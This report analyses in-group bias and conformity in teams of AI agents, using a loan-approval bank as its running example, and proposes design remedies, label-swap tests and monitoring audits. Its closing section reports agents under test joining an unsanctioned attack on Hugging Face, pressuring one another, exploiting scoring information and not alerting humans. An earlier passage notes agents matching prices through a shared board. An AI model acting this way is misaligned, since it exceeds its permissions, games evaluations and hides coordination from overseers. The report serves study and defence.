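Anthropic's discussion experiment used this design in scenarios that included hiring, investment and buying property. On most Claude models, groups did far worse than a single agent with all the facts. The single agent's result rules out a lack of ability, so the loss comes from how the group exchanges and uses its information. Finding out where requires the discussion logs. If the decisive fact never appears in them, the member that had it failed to pass it on. If it appears but the votes don't change, the others gave it too little weight.

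This can happen without favouritism, but labels could make it worse. The bank can test this by giving the decisive fact to a Blue agent in some runs and a Green agent in others. If a mostly Blue team finds the right answer less often when a Green agent has the fact, group bias is causing the team to lose information.

### One agent that decides for everyone

The bank may instead let the rules agent read the other agents' reports and decide alone. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*. One agent made the decision after reading answers and reasons from five peers. The experimenters had secretly told some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer, while the others tried to solve the problem.

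With five honest peers, the deciding agent was about as accurate as it was alone, or slightly more accurate. Most models withstood one or two wrong peers, but their accuracy collapsed with three. With five wrong peers, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time. Because each wrong peer replaced an honest one, the decline reflects both pressure from wrong answers and the loss of right ones.

Following the majority can be reasonable when peers judge independently, but the peers who were wrong in this experiment agreed because they had the same instruction. The deciding agent could discover this only by finding the flaw in their arguments.

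The style of peers' arguments affected accuracy, as did the number of peers. When a single wrong peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, accuracy fell on most tasks. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on questions about social stereotypes where the text gave enough information to answer correctly. It was also more likely to be wrong on general-knowledge questions when three wrong peers stressed their expertise or laid out a formal argument. Such rhetoric did not further reduce the accuracy of the smaller Qwen2.5 7B, so the more capable model was easier to mislead in this way.

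This makes group favouritism harder to diagnose. If the department behind Team Blue uses a longer report template, the rules agent might side with Blue because of the length and ignore the label. The tester can check by swapping the templates or cutting all reports to the same length.

A similar problem arises with model families. Peers on stronger models were generally more persuasive, but in several tasks wrong peers running on Qwen2.5 14B misled a Qwen deciding agent more than wrong peers running on GPT-4o did. Ko and colleagues suggest that an argument is more convincing when its style is similar to the deciding agent's own. A tester reading a log couldn't tell this effect from an agent favoring peers because they belong to its model family, so the tester again needs to keep the text the same and change the label. The models in these experiments are old, although Ko and colleagues found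 a similar weakness when a reasoning model made the decision.

### Testing the whole team at several sizes

None of these experiments gave the agents group labels, so none measured in-group favouritism. Flint's agents came to prefer a word, the hiring and fairness experiments measured unequal treatment of candidates, customers and students, and Anthropic and Ko measured lost accuracy. By contrast, Del Giudice and colleagues found that agents formed factions, and *Truth or Tribe* found that agents conformed to similar peers. Both are forms of group favouritism because they depended on visible labels or personas.

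In a working team, several of these biases can affect the same decision. The tester can separate them by running the same borderline applications through four versions of the team. The approval rates might be:

| Version | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone, on average | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Separate answers, counted as votes | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Discussion without team labels | 73% | 48% | 25 points |
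| Discussion with team labels | 75% | 47% | 28 points |

Voting adds 8 points to the gap, discussion adds 7 and the labels add 3. Favouritism between Blue and Green can explain only the last 3 points, so removing the team names would leave most of the gap. A tester who compared only the top and bottom rows might have blamed the labels for all 18 extra points. With 200 applications from each sex, the standard error of each gap is about 5 points, so the bank would need many more applications, or repeated runs of the same ones, to be sure that the labels have any effect.

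Testing the agents individually directly supplies only the top row. The second row can be calculated from their answers, but the other two depend on what agents do after reading one another's messages. An agent that seems neutral with an empty memory may show bias once it has a history, and a judge whose bias seems harmless may affect the decision only when another agent is also biased.

The bank also can't use the results for a team of five to predict those for a team of 25. Voting alone would widen the gap from 18 points to 35. Interaction could strengthen a preference further or, as with Llama, reverse it. But Chen found that favouritism based on shared history became weaker in larger teams, so adding agents could reduce one bias and increase another. The bank should test a team of the size it plans to use, plus at least one smaller and one larger team, with the same voting rule and about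 the same share of Blue agents in each.

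## Reducing group bias when designing the system

The simplest way to stop agents from acting on a group label is to keep it out of everything they read. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend showing agents only what the task requires, such as which peer can check for fraud, while the coordinating software keeps a private record of the team and model behind each message. The bank could then trace a bad approval to the agent that caused it without revealing that agent's team to the others.

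### Hiding identity from the agents

In games run by Del Giudice and colleagues, factions formed in every set-up with visible labels and in none without them. Hiding labels also saves money, because labelled groups used more tokens and failed more often, so they needed 1.5 to 2.2 times as many tokens per success as unlabelled groups.

A label can remain in places the operator forgets, such as an agent's name ("green-fraud-2") or a note in memory. Agents might also reveal their model family through their writing style, but this seems to be a small problem. In the same games, agents mentioned model families only when they could see the labels, and similar writing style alone produced no factions, so the bank probably doesn't need to disguise how its agents write.

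Stable names are a harder problem. Chen's agents went on favouring their group after the labels disappeared because they recognised peers by name, and they stopped only when the names changed too. Yet the unlabelled agents in the election and removal games kept names like "agent_3" throughout and formed no factions. This is probably because Chen's logs had recorded each peer's group, while names in the unlabelled games had never appeared next to a label. If so, a new system can use stable names as long as it never shows a label, but an operator who removes labels from a running system also has to rename the agents or remove the labels from their logs.

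Giving agents new names for every case would prevent recognition completely, but it would also hide any reputation an agent has earned. Choi and colleagues examined this drawback in debates where agents were not told which answer was their own. On medical questions, hiding this reduced how often agents adopted a peer's answer from 52.2% to 34.8% when the peer had a doctor persona, and from 64.3% to 42.9% when it had a general assistant persona. Both rates fell by a third, and Choi and colleagues conclude that anonymity did not waste expertise in this set-up.

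This is weak evidence. The doctor and the assistant were about equally accurate, so the doctor had no greater expertise for the group to ignore. The standard prompt also labels a peer's answer only "Agent Opinion 1", so the agents may not have known which peer was the doctor. And the percentages are consistent with counts as small as 12 and 8 out of 23 for the doctor, and 9 and 6 out of 14 for the assistant.

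Anonymity left the accuracy of these debates largely unchanged. Choi and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this when all agents hold the same beliefs. Suppose an agent has 6 units of belief in "reject" and 4 in "approve", and hearing a peer's answer adds 1 unit to that option. A peer with the same beliefs says "reject" 60% of the time, so the average share of the agent's belief in "reject" after hearing the peer is 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the same as before. Hiding who spoke adds no evidence, so it can make a debate fairer without making it more accurate.

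The bank can still use the agents' track records by having the software weight each vote by the agent's past accuracy. Suppose the fraud agent has been right on 90% of past files and each of the other four agents on 60%. Assume also that approval and rejection are equally likely to be right and that the agents' mistakes are independent. If the fraud agent votes to reject and the other four vote to approve, its vote favours rejection by 9 to 1, while their votes together favour approval by 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. The software should therefore reject, and no agent needs to know whose vote decided the case.

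If agents have to weigh the reports themselves, the software could label each message with a temporary name and the sender's accuracy record. Nobody has tested this as a remedy for group bias. A precise record such as "183 of 201 correct" could identify the sender, so an approximate accuracy range would be safer.

### Collecting answers before discussion

Soffer and colleagues recommend that each agent commit to an answer before seeing any peer's answer, and that the system combine these answers before discussion starts. A peer's label then can't affect the first answer. They did not test this approach, but the logic is sound, and it adds only about one call per agent.

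Having agents answer alone before a discussion does little good if they can then revise freely, because the protection comes from counting their first answers. The models Qu and colleagues tested all answered alone first, but still gave up most of their right answers when their peers agreed on a wrong one. In Madigan's finance experiment, separate drafts before the discussion made some teams fairer and others less fair.

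The bank could keep the agents' first votes unless the discussion produces new evidence. The affordability agent, for example, would have to name the document and figure that led it to change "reject" to "approve". Qu and colleagues suggest a similar check for future work, in which a model looks for evidence for and against each peer's answer before revising its own.

Counting the agents' first answers works poorly when each agent holds a different piece of the evidence, because they can all reason sensibly from what they have and still agree on the wrong answer. The agents should therefore share their findings, but not their recommendations, before they vote. The income agent would report the $12,000 insurance payout and where it appears in the file, but not whether it favours approval. Independent votes also do not correct a bias that all the agents share, and a majority vote can enlarge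 it.

### Telling agents to ignore identity

Some systems need visible identities, for instance because agents have to choose whom to ask for help. The operator can then try instructions. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei and colleagues compared three of them on GPT-4o, using the three-agent test with questions from MMLU-Pro:

- The identity-blind instruction adds a short paragraph to the prompt. It tells the agent to judge each answer on "its factual correctness, not on who said it", and a line at the end repeats the point.
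- Counterfactual reasoning takes three steps. The agent lists reasons why each peer might be wrong, then reasons why each might be right, and then decides.
- Added perspectives also take three steps. The agent writes what a neutral "Logician" would say about the two answers, then what a "Skeptic" would say, and then combines these views with its own and its peers'.

All three remedies reduced the tribe coefficient, the measure of favouritism in that test. The identity-blind instruction reduced it most and the added perspectives least. The identity-blind instruction also took the least compute, since it needs one call to the model instead of three.

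Lei and colleagues suggest that an explicit instruction to ignore identity is enough, without a complex chain of reasoning. The wording of the prompts supports this, since only the identity-blind instruction names the bias and forbids it from the start. In the counterfactual prompt, "who said what" appears only in the last step, after the agent has invented reasons why a false answer might be right. The prompt for added perspectives ends with a request to include the agent's own view "based on your persona", which brings back the identity that the Logician was supposed to ignore.

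The ranking may also overstate how well the simple instruction works, because the instruction describes almost exactly what the test measures. An agent can lower its tribe coefficient by ignoring both peers or by believing both equally often, and neither would make it more accurate. Lei and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the three remedies. They tested the remedies on only one model, from 2024, so a bank should treat the instruction as an easy first attempt that still needs a test. Changing the sampling temperature is even easier, but it had no systematic effect on the bias.

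An identity-blind instruction has the same drawback as hiding names, because an agent that follows it literally will ignore a colleague's good track record as well as their team colour. The bank could word the instruction more narrowly: "Ignore team names. You may consider how often a colleague has been right about this kind of question."

### Requiring written reasoning

Soffer and colleagues repeated their experiments with one change to the prompt, asking models to explain their reasoning before answering instead of replying with only a letter. The table shows how often the models adopted the majority's wrong answer:

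| Peers | Letter only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| In-group majority | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Out-group majority | 7.6% | 5.6% |
| In-group majority, correct out-group ally | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Out-group majority, correct in-group ally | 5.2% | 3.9% |

Reasoning halved conformity when there were no labels, and a correct outsider no longer made results worse on average. Soffer and colleagues say that reasoning neutralises the group effects, because with reasoning, neither kind of unanimous labelled majority had a significantly different effect from an unlabelled one.

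Reasoning removed about three quarters of the original 9.1-point gap, which is a large improvement for one line in a prompt. The models still followed a majority labelled as their own group more often than one labelled as the other group (8.1% against 5.6%), and this difference is highly significant. The gap was 3.2 points for colours and 3.3 for model families, and only the difference between AI and human peers was no longer significant.

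Reasoning uses more tokens and slows answers. Soffer and colleagues point out that operators often limit it to save money, and may bring the bias back without noticing. Reasoning may also reduce bias only on questions it can settle, as the election games suggested.

Reasoning can also make agents harder to correct. Qu and colleagues found that when peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, reasoning cut the share of right answers that models abandoned from 63.9% to 36.5%. But it also made models less likely to adopt a right answer when they had started with a wrong one. They suggest that a model relies on its own earlier reasoning, which remained in the conversation. Soffer and colleagues started a fresh session before showing the peers' answers, so their models had no earlier reasoning to rely on. However, they used only questions that the models first got right, so they couldn't test whether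 reasoning made models less likely to correct wrong answers. An operator could try removing an agent's earlier reasoning before it reads its peers' answers, though nobody has directly compared removing the reasoning with keeping it.

Asking models to reconsider their answers has a similar problem. Qu and colleagues did this after the models had responded to their peers. It reduced how often models abandoned right answers when all peers were wrong, from 63.9% to 41.2%, but it also reduced how often they corrected wrong answers when all peers were right, from 52.7% to 33.4%. The models mostly went back to their first answers, whether or not those had been right.

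Whether the second look helps depends on how accurate the peers are. Suppose that in 100 files they are unanimously wrong about 4 that the affordability agent had right, and unanimously right about 10 that it had wrong. At these rates, the second look saves about 0.9 of the agent's right answers but loses about 1.9 of the peers' corrections. It helps overall only if unanimous mistakes are at least 85% as common as unanimous corrections, and there would be little reason to keep a team like that.

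### Credentials

An operator might mark some agents as reliable so that other agents' trust is justified rather than based on arbitrary loyalty. Soffer and colleagues tried this with two credentials, "safety-aligned" and "safety-audited". When they didn't tell the model whether it had the credential itself, its conformity to a wrong majority with the credential rose from 13.3% to an average of 19.6% (19.2% for "safety-aligned" and 20.0% for "safety-audited"). Its conformity to a wrong majority without the credential fell to 6.2%.

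They then told the models whether they had the credential themselves, which gave each model an in-group:

| Model's own status | Wrong majority has the credential | Wrong majority lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the credential | 23.5% | 2.9% |
| Not stated | 19.6% | 6.2% |
| Lacks the credential | 18.9% | 11.8% |

Agents conformed more when they shared the majority's status, by 4.6 points when the majority had the credential (18.9% to 23.5%) and by 8.9 points when it didn't (2.9% to 11.8%). The average increase is about 7 points, not far below the 9.1 points that ordinary labels produced. Giving the majority the credential also raised conformity by about 14 points on average. Labelling peers as trustworthy therefore added a second bias without removing the group bias.

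The extra trust was unwarranted, because a safety audit is no evidence that an agent knows science or logic. When the model and the wrong majority both had the credential, a correct dissenter without it raised conformity from 23.5% to 35.8%.

Job titles have a smaller effect in the same direction. Qu and colleagues gave one of six peers a title such as "team leader" when three peers were right and the other three each gave a different wrong answer. With the title, models abandoned 20.6% of their right answers, up from 15.6% without it, and corrected 30.4% of their wrong ones, down from 32.7%. They also increased the number of titled peers from one to five, and the share of models' answers that switched to the titled peers' choice rose by about 30 percentage points when that choice was right and 28 when it was wrong. But each additional titled peer also added a vote for that choice, so much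 of this rise may have come from the number of peers who agreed rather than their titles.

A credential in a prompt is only text, so any agent that can write to its peers can claim one. Soffer and colleagues recommend authenticating messages outside the model. This would stop an impostor from posing as the bank's audited fraud agent, but the real agent could still be wrong, so its messages would need to be weighted by its track record.

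### Training and mixed teams

An operator that runs open-weight models can also try to remove the bias through training. The closest evidence comes from KAIROS, the simulated quiz contest in which past agreement made models trust their peers. Song and colleagues compared prompts that encouraged confidence or reflection with two kinds of training. The first showed models the correct answers to training questions, along with peers' answers and the history of earlier rounds. The second was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely.

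In the 2025 version of their paper, Song and colleagues got the best overall results from GRPO with peers in the training examples, free-form reasoning and a reward only for the right final answer. A more elaborate reward for arguing in contrasting voices did not do better. But the best set-up also made models less robust to social influence than they were before training. In the 2026 version, they report that carefully configured GRPO improves both robustness and performance in smaller models, while larger models benefit from prompting.

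The way the 2025 version measures robustness may explain part of this conflict. It divides the change in accuracy when peers are present by the model's accuracy when it answers alone. Suppose training raises a model's accuracy from 60% to 75% alone and from 54% to 64% with peers. The model now gets more questions right with peers, but its relative loss has grown from 10% to about 15%, so it counts as less robust. A bank that uses the model only in a team should care more about the 64% accuracy with peers.

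Neither version tested group labels, so it is unclear whether training would reduce group bias. In-group and out-group peers would have to be right equally often in the training examples. If Green peers were wrong more often, the model would learn to distrust them.

Designers can mix model families instead of changing the models themselves. Agents that run on one model tend to make the same mistakes, and a different model may catch them. Suppose the bank's five agents are copies of a model that is right 80% of the time, and that they effectively share one judgement in half of all cases and err independently in the rest. Their majority is right about 87% of the time. Replacing two of them with a weaker model that is right only 60% of the time also gives about 87%, if all five then err independently. Mixing therefore helps here only if the copies share their judgement more than half the time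 or the new model is right more than 60% of the time.

Mixing model families can do more harm than good when labels are visible, because agents can then side with their own family. Del Giudice and colleagues didn't compare mixed teams with single-family ones, so the net benefit is unknown. Adding outsiders doesn't cancel favouritism. Lei and colleagues gave GPT-4o four peers in different mixes of in-group and out-group. In every mix, including one with a single in-group peer, wrong in-group peers misled it more than wrong out-group peers did. Mixing families is most promising when agents can't see which family the others belong to.

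### Shaping the history that agents see first

An operator might also prevent favouritism by making sure that an agent's first experiences are even-handed, though nobody has tried this in a working system. When Chen gave agents scripted histories, they showed little favouritism after an even-handed one, but on most models they showed a lot after one in which each group favoured itself.

The bank could run its first few dozen files with labels hidden and have the software send requests for help to Blue and Green equally. The agents' logs would then begin with a record of fair treatment on both sides. This is better than writing a fictional history, which would put false statements into the records that auditors rely on. The log should still record real mistakes, even if that leaves the groups with unequal reputations, because the aim is equal treatment.

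This remedy has limits. Chen hid the labels when agents made their choices after the scripted histories, so an even-handed history might not offset a label that agents can see when they decide. The scripts were also short, and some models changed their behavior after only two rounds of new experience, so one bad week between the teams could undo the scripts' effect. Finally, Chen measured how agents divided points, and an agent that shares its time fairly may still believe a false income figure more readily when it comes from Blue.

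### The label-swap acceptance test

Several of these remedies can appear to reduce group bias because agents have started to ignore all other agents. Before the bank starts using its system, it should rerun the same files with the group labels swapped, count how many decisions change, and check whether the decisions are right.

To find group bias, the tester has to move other agents between teams while keeping the deciding agent on the same team. Swapping all the Blue and Green labels leaves every agent with the same teammates, so it can't reveal group bias. Soffer and colleagues used that swap only to rule out a preference for one colour.

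Suppose the affordability agent, labeled Blue, makes the final decision, and the bank has 400 files with known answers on which the credit and fraud agents disagree. The credit agent is right on 200 and the fraud agent on the other 200. In the first run, the credit agent is labeled Blue and the fraud agent Green. In the second, they swap labels in the message headers, names and memory notes, but their reports stay identical. The affordability agent therefore sees every file once with its teammate right and once with its teammate wrong. Some decisions will change by chance, so a third run repeats the first to measure how many.

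The bank tries this with no remedy, with the instruction "Rely on your own judgement, not your colleagues'", and with an instruction to ignore team names. The results might be:

| Version | Decisions changed by swap | Changed by plain rerun | Accuracy, Blue peer right | Accuracy, Blue peer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 120 (30%) | 24 (6%) | 88% | 64% |
| Rely on own judgement | 28 (7%) | 24 (6%) | 71% | 70% |
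| Ignore team names | 26 (6.5%) | 24 (6%) | 82% | 81% |

Without a remedy, the swap changes 96 more decisions than chance does, and the agent is 24 points more accurate when its teammate is right. Both instructions reduce the number of changed decisions to about the chance level. But the first does this by making the agent disregard useful reports, and average accuracy falls from 76% to 70.5%. The second raises it to 81.5%. A tester who counted only changed decisions would have passed both instructions, and a tester who checked only the files with a wrong Blue peer would have considered both improvements.

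The sample must be large enough to test against the pass mark. With 400 files and a chance rate of 6%, an excess of up to about 13 changed decisions could easily be due to chance. To detect an excess of 2 percentage points, the bank would need roughly 1,100 files.

If the system hides labels, the same test can check for leaks. The tester swaps the two agents' teams in the set-up, and nothing the affordability agent reads should change. If more decisions change than in a rerun without the swap, a team name is probably still reaching the agent, perhaps through a report template or an old note in its memory.

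## Monitoring agents in operation

A system that passes the label-swap test can still become biased later. Its agents' logs grow, the operator replaces models, and an update may put team names back into a message header. The operator therefore has to look for group bias in the records of ordinary work, but those records can look normal while agents treat the two groups differently.

### Lee's 500-turn simulation

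Lee showed how this can happen in simulated societies of 20 agents, split evenly between two groups, Kappa and Tilon. On each turn, one agent met a random peer and chose to compliment it, cooperate, stay neutral, gossip about a third agent, criticise or offer an alliance. Each simulation lasted 500 turns, so each agent acted about 25 times. Lee ran 20 simulations per condition on each of six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

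In one condition, agents never saw a peer's group. In another, the prompt showed the groups of both agents and of everyone else. A third condition kept the labels visible and added scarcity by letting each agent cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns. The software turned any further attempt into a neutral action.

Each agent had a trust score for every peer, from 0 to 1, which started at 0.5 and appeared in its prompt. Fixed rules changed the scores. A compliment raised the sender's trust in the recipient by 0.15 and cooperation raised it by 0.20, while criticism lowered it by 0.15 and a neutral action left it alone. Compliments and cooperation also raised the recipient's trust in the sender by the same amount. Lee's two main measures are:

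action homophily = average trust change from an action toward the in-group − average trust change from an action toward the out-group

trust bias = average final trust in in-group peers − average final trust in out-group peers

Both measures were close to zero on every model when labels were hidden, and positive on every model when labels were visible. In one log, a Qwen3 agent from Kappa greeted a Tilon agent neutrally and complimented a Kappa agent on the next turn, although its trust in both agents was 0.50.

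Llama 3.1's bias towards its own group did not show in its action totals. About 85% of its actions were compliments, and no type of action became more or less common by more than 0.6 percentage points when the group labels appeared. But Llama complimented its own group 11.9 points more often than the other, roughly 91% against 79%. The extra compliments for one group offset the missing ones for the other. No model criticised or gossiped more.

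Lee's conclusion that ordinary audits of action logs can't detect this bias is right for Llama and Gemma, but too strong for the other four models, whose totals shifted by 3.4 to 9.8 points. Falcon gave about 9 points fewer compliments and more neutral responses, which an operator with records from before the labels were added would probably notice. The operator would still need to know who received each action to see which agents were treated worse. The labels lowered Falcon's average trust in the other group from 0.67 to 0.62 but left its trust in its own group at 0.67.

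### What the trust rules add

In Lee's simulation, the agents chose their actions and the rules converted those actions into trust, with a compliment worth 0.15 and cooperation worth 0.20. With labels visible, Qwen3 complimented its own group 14.6 percentage points more often and cooperated with it 15.8 points more often. Its action homophily is 0.146 × 0.15 + 0.158 × 0.20, or about 0.054. If Lee had set the value of cooperation at 0.10, the same choices would have given about 0.038.

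Trust bias depends on the rules even more. Twenty agents form 380 pairs of sender and recipient, so in 500 turns an agent acts toward any given peer about 1.3 times and that peer acts toward it about 1.3 times. A friendly action raises trust on both sides, so each trust score has about 2.6 chances to change. Multiplying action homophily by 2.6 gives the trust bias that would result if the changes simply added up:

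| Model | Action homophily | Trust bias by simple addition | Trust bias observed | Trust bias observed with scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.054 | 0.142 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 0.021 | 0.055 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.022 | 0.058 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.019 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.011 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

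The observed figures are lower than the simple sums, probably because trust can't rise above 1. OLMo mostly cooperated, which raises trust fastest, and its figure is half the simple sum. Falcon was mostly neutral, and its figure is only about a sixth below the simple sum.

Lee estimates that each percentage point of difference in targeting adds about 0.012 to trust bias after 500 turns. This looks about three times too high. Under the published rules, each point would add about 0.004 (0.01 × 0.15 × 2.6). Llama's gap of 11.9 points produced a trust bias of 0.033, compared with the 0.14 expected from Lee's estimate.

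Lee also describes the differences as compounding. Trust bias was still growing at turn 500, but it would also grow if a constant amount were added each turn. If the differences were compounding, the gap in actions would widen as the trust scores diverged, and the averages don't show that. An operator should therefore watch how agents act, because an accumulated trust score also depends on the rules in the operator's own software.

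Scarcity did not significantly increase the bias in any model. Some of the apparent decrease occurred because the software blocked the actions that let agents show the most favouritism. OLMo's share of cooperative actions fell from 68% to about 23%. Lee proposes also checking whom the blocked attempts targeted, which is a good reason to log attempts as well as completed actions.

Chen objects that Lee's design doesn't separate the effect of labels from that of history, or control for agents recognising individuals. The objection about recognition matters less here, because agents could also recognise one another by name when labels were hidden, and no gap between the groups appeared. Chen's alias control addresses favouritism that continues after labels are removed, which couldn't occur here because labels stayed either hidden or visible for a whole simulation. A bigger limitation is that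 all six models are small, and several newer models divided points evenly in Chen's live tests.

### A targeting audit

A targeting audit checks whom each action was directed at. For every action, the bank's software should record the time, the sender, the recipient, both agents' teams, the type of action, whether it succeeded, and which team names the sender could see. It can store the team assignments in a record that the agents never read.

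The audit also needs a record of the opportunities that agents passed up. If the affordability agent answered 30 requests from Blue peers and 20 from Green peers, Blue peers may just have asked more often. Dividing requests answered by requests received for each group allows a fair comparison. Other useful rates are the share of reports an agent accepts without rechecking and the share of relevant findings it passes on.

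Lee's software picked each agent's partner, but agents in a working system often choose whom to contact, and that choice can be biased. The affordability agent has two Blue peers and two Green ones, so without any preference it would send half its requests for help to each team. The fraud agent is on the Green team and has one Green peer and three Blue ones, so without any preference it would send only a quarter of its requests to its own team.

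Suppose the affordability agent responds positively to 60% of requests from its own team and 48% of requests from the other. A standard test divides the difference by the amount that chance would typically produce:

z = (in-group rate − out-group rate) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the positive rate over all requests, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of requests from the two teams. With 100 requests from each team, p is 0.54 and z is 0.12 ÷ 0.070, or about 1.7. This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, so chance could plausibly explain the gap. With 1,000 from each, the same rates give a z of about 5.4, and chance is no longer a reasonable explanation.

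This calculation assumes that the actions are independent, which they rarely are. Ten requests about one confusing application may all get the same response. If actions come in batches of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each batch, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, and z falls from 5.4 to 3.2. A simpler precaution is to calculate one gap per day or per batch of files and test whether the average gap differs from zero.

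Repeated audits also produce false alarms. If the bank tests five agents every week, it makes 260 comparisons a year, and a threshold of 1.96 would flag about 13 of them by chance. A threshold of 3 would flag fewer than one. The bank needs about 500 independent actions toward each team to have an 80% chance of detecting the 12-point gap at that threshold, and about 2,900 to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

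An audit can miss bias when agents nearly always do the same thing. In another version of the simulation, Lee's prompt told agents that their groups were competing. Llama, Mistral and Gemma then complimented everyone 98% to 99% of the time, which left a gap of only 1 to 3 points. If its agents answer almost every request, the bank should compare something that varies more, such as how long the answers take.

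Searching the agents' written reasoning for team names is simpler, but it is a poor measure of bias. In a rerun that recorded reasoning, Lee found group names in 6.9% to 30.5% of reasoning statements with labels visible and in at most 1.1% with labels hidden. They appeared in 27.4% of OLMo's statements and 14.2% of Qwen3's, although Qwen3 was far more biased. Lee reads the mentions as evidence that the models deliberately used group membership to decide. However, the prompt asked for the action before the reasoning, so the reasoning may have been written afterwards to justify the action. A team name in the reasoning is a good reason to inspect a case, but its absence doesn't show that the agent is unbiased.

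### Recognised individuals and earned reputations

A gap between teams may come from how one agent is treated. Suppose the 48% rate toward Green combines 30% toward the fraud agent with 66% toward the rules agent. The affordability agent then treats the rules agent better than its own teammates, so the gap reflects its treatment of the fraud agent rather than a bias against Green. The bank can check whether a gap comes from one agent by giving the agents new names and rerunning a sample of files outside live decisions, as in Chen's alias control, or by watching how the team treats a newcomer.

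The treatment may also be deserved. Suppose the audit measures how often the affordability agent accepts reports without rechecking them, and the bank sorts the reports by the sender's past accuracy on similar work:

| Sender's record | Blue reports | Accepted | Green reports | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 65% | 32 | 65% |
| Weak | 20 | 40% | 68 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 60% | 100 | 48% |

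The overall gap is again 12 points, but the agent treats Blue and Green reports the same way when their senders have equally good records. Forcing the two totals to match would make the agent accept more weak reports or recheck more strong ones.

The accuracy records have to be fair. If both teams make mistakes in 10% of reports, but agents recheck 60% of Green reports and 30% of Blue ones, they will find mistakes in 6% of Green reports and 3% of Blue ones. The extra checking will make Green look twice as error-prone, and sorting by these records would hide the bias that produced them. The bank should measure accuracy by having people check a random sample from each team.

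The Green agents' acceptance rates also help show whether in-group favouritism explains the gap. Suppose they accept 58% of Blue reports and 50% of Green ones. Both teams then favour Blue reports, the Blue agents by 12 percentage points and the Green agents by 8. The average preference for Blue is 10 points, while the average preference for one's own team is only (12 − 8) ÷ 2, or 2 points. In-group favouritism therefore explains little of the gap.

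### Signals in joint decisions

To monitor joint decisions, the bank needs each agent's answer before contact with its peers, a record of what it then read, and its final answer. It can then calculate how often agents change their answers and in whose favour.

Suppose the affordability agent disagreed with Blue peers on 200 files and switched to their answer on 80 (40%), and disagreed with Green peers on 200 similar files and switched to theirs on 50 (25%). When the bank reruns a sample and asks the agent to check its answers without showing it any messages, it changes 8% of them. Peers therefore seem to account for 32 points of the switching toward Blue and 17 points toward Green. The 15-point difference might be group bias, subject to the same checks on records and individuals.

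The bank also has to find out whether the switches improved the decisions. Loan outcomes are a poor guide, because they take months to appear and the bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. People would have to review a random sample of switched decisions, including rejections.

An agreement graph, like the one Del Giudice and colleagues used to find factions, can show which agents side with each other. To monitor influence, the bank should count only cases where the recipient changed its answer. Otherwise, two agents that read the same tax return and reached the same conclusion will look like leader and follower.

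Agents that agree before any contact can't be conforming to their peers, but they may agree because they share a model. If they agree only after contact, a good argument may have persuaded them or they may simply have conformed, so the bank needs to see what new evidence their messages contained.

"Contact" must also include anything that more than one agent can read. When Anthropic removed all direct channels between agents competing on price, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. The bank should therefore log what agents read as well as what they send. Suppose the agents' separate first answers were unanimous on 55% of files during testing and are now unanimous on 75% of similar files. The agents may have found a shared note, or an update may have made their models more alike.

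### Peer pressure in the Hugging Face incident

Most evidence about group behaviour in agents comes from staged experiments. An exception came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR sent two investigators to OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

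The agents quickly began to treat one another as members of a group. Their reasoning referred to the "collective" and to their "peers", and many shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. This is only loosely related to in-group favouritism, because the board had no rival group to treat worse, but it shows that agents can come to think of themselves as a group without an operator assigning them to one.

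Agents seldom gave helping the group as a reason for joining the attack. METR had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Of these, 97 cited information about how the test was scored, and 21 cited helping peers or the collective. Some agents showed loyalty more clearly by running experiments that could ruin their own tasks to gain information for the others. But many believed they had already lost their chance of passing, so the sacrifice may have seemed small. One reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

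Agents also pressured one another. Some recruited peers that had little of their working budget left. When one recruit tried to postpone a risky experiment, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds. The recruit wrote that it should "obey collective" and decided to go ahead, though METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment. Another agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, partly because its peers were "doing it".

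Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. METR describes one agent that refused entirely and another that limited what it would do. In a separate case, an agent asked on the board whether it could email a researcher, another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first agent complied. A single objection could therefore stop an agent, at least when it had asked before acting.

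A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and some raised the matter with the board instead. The bank should give its agents a way to report problems to a person outside the team, then test whether they use it when their teammates are the problem.

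The 90% figure is not a general rate of conformity. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have encouraged something they were already inclined to do. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* supports this. The 22% of test tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. There was also no comparison group of similar agents that found the same opportunity without peers.

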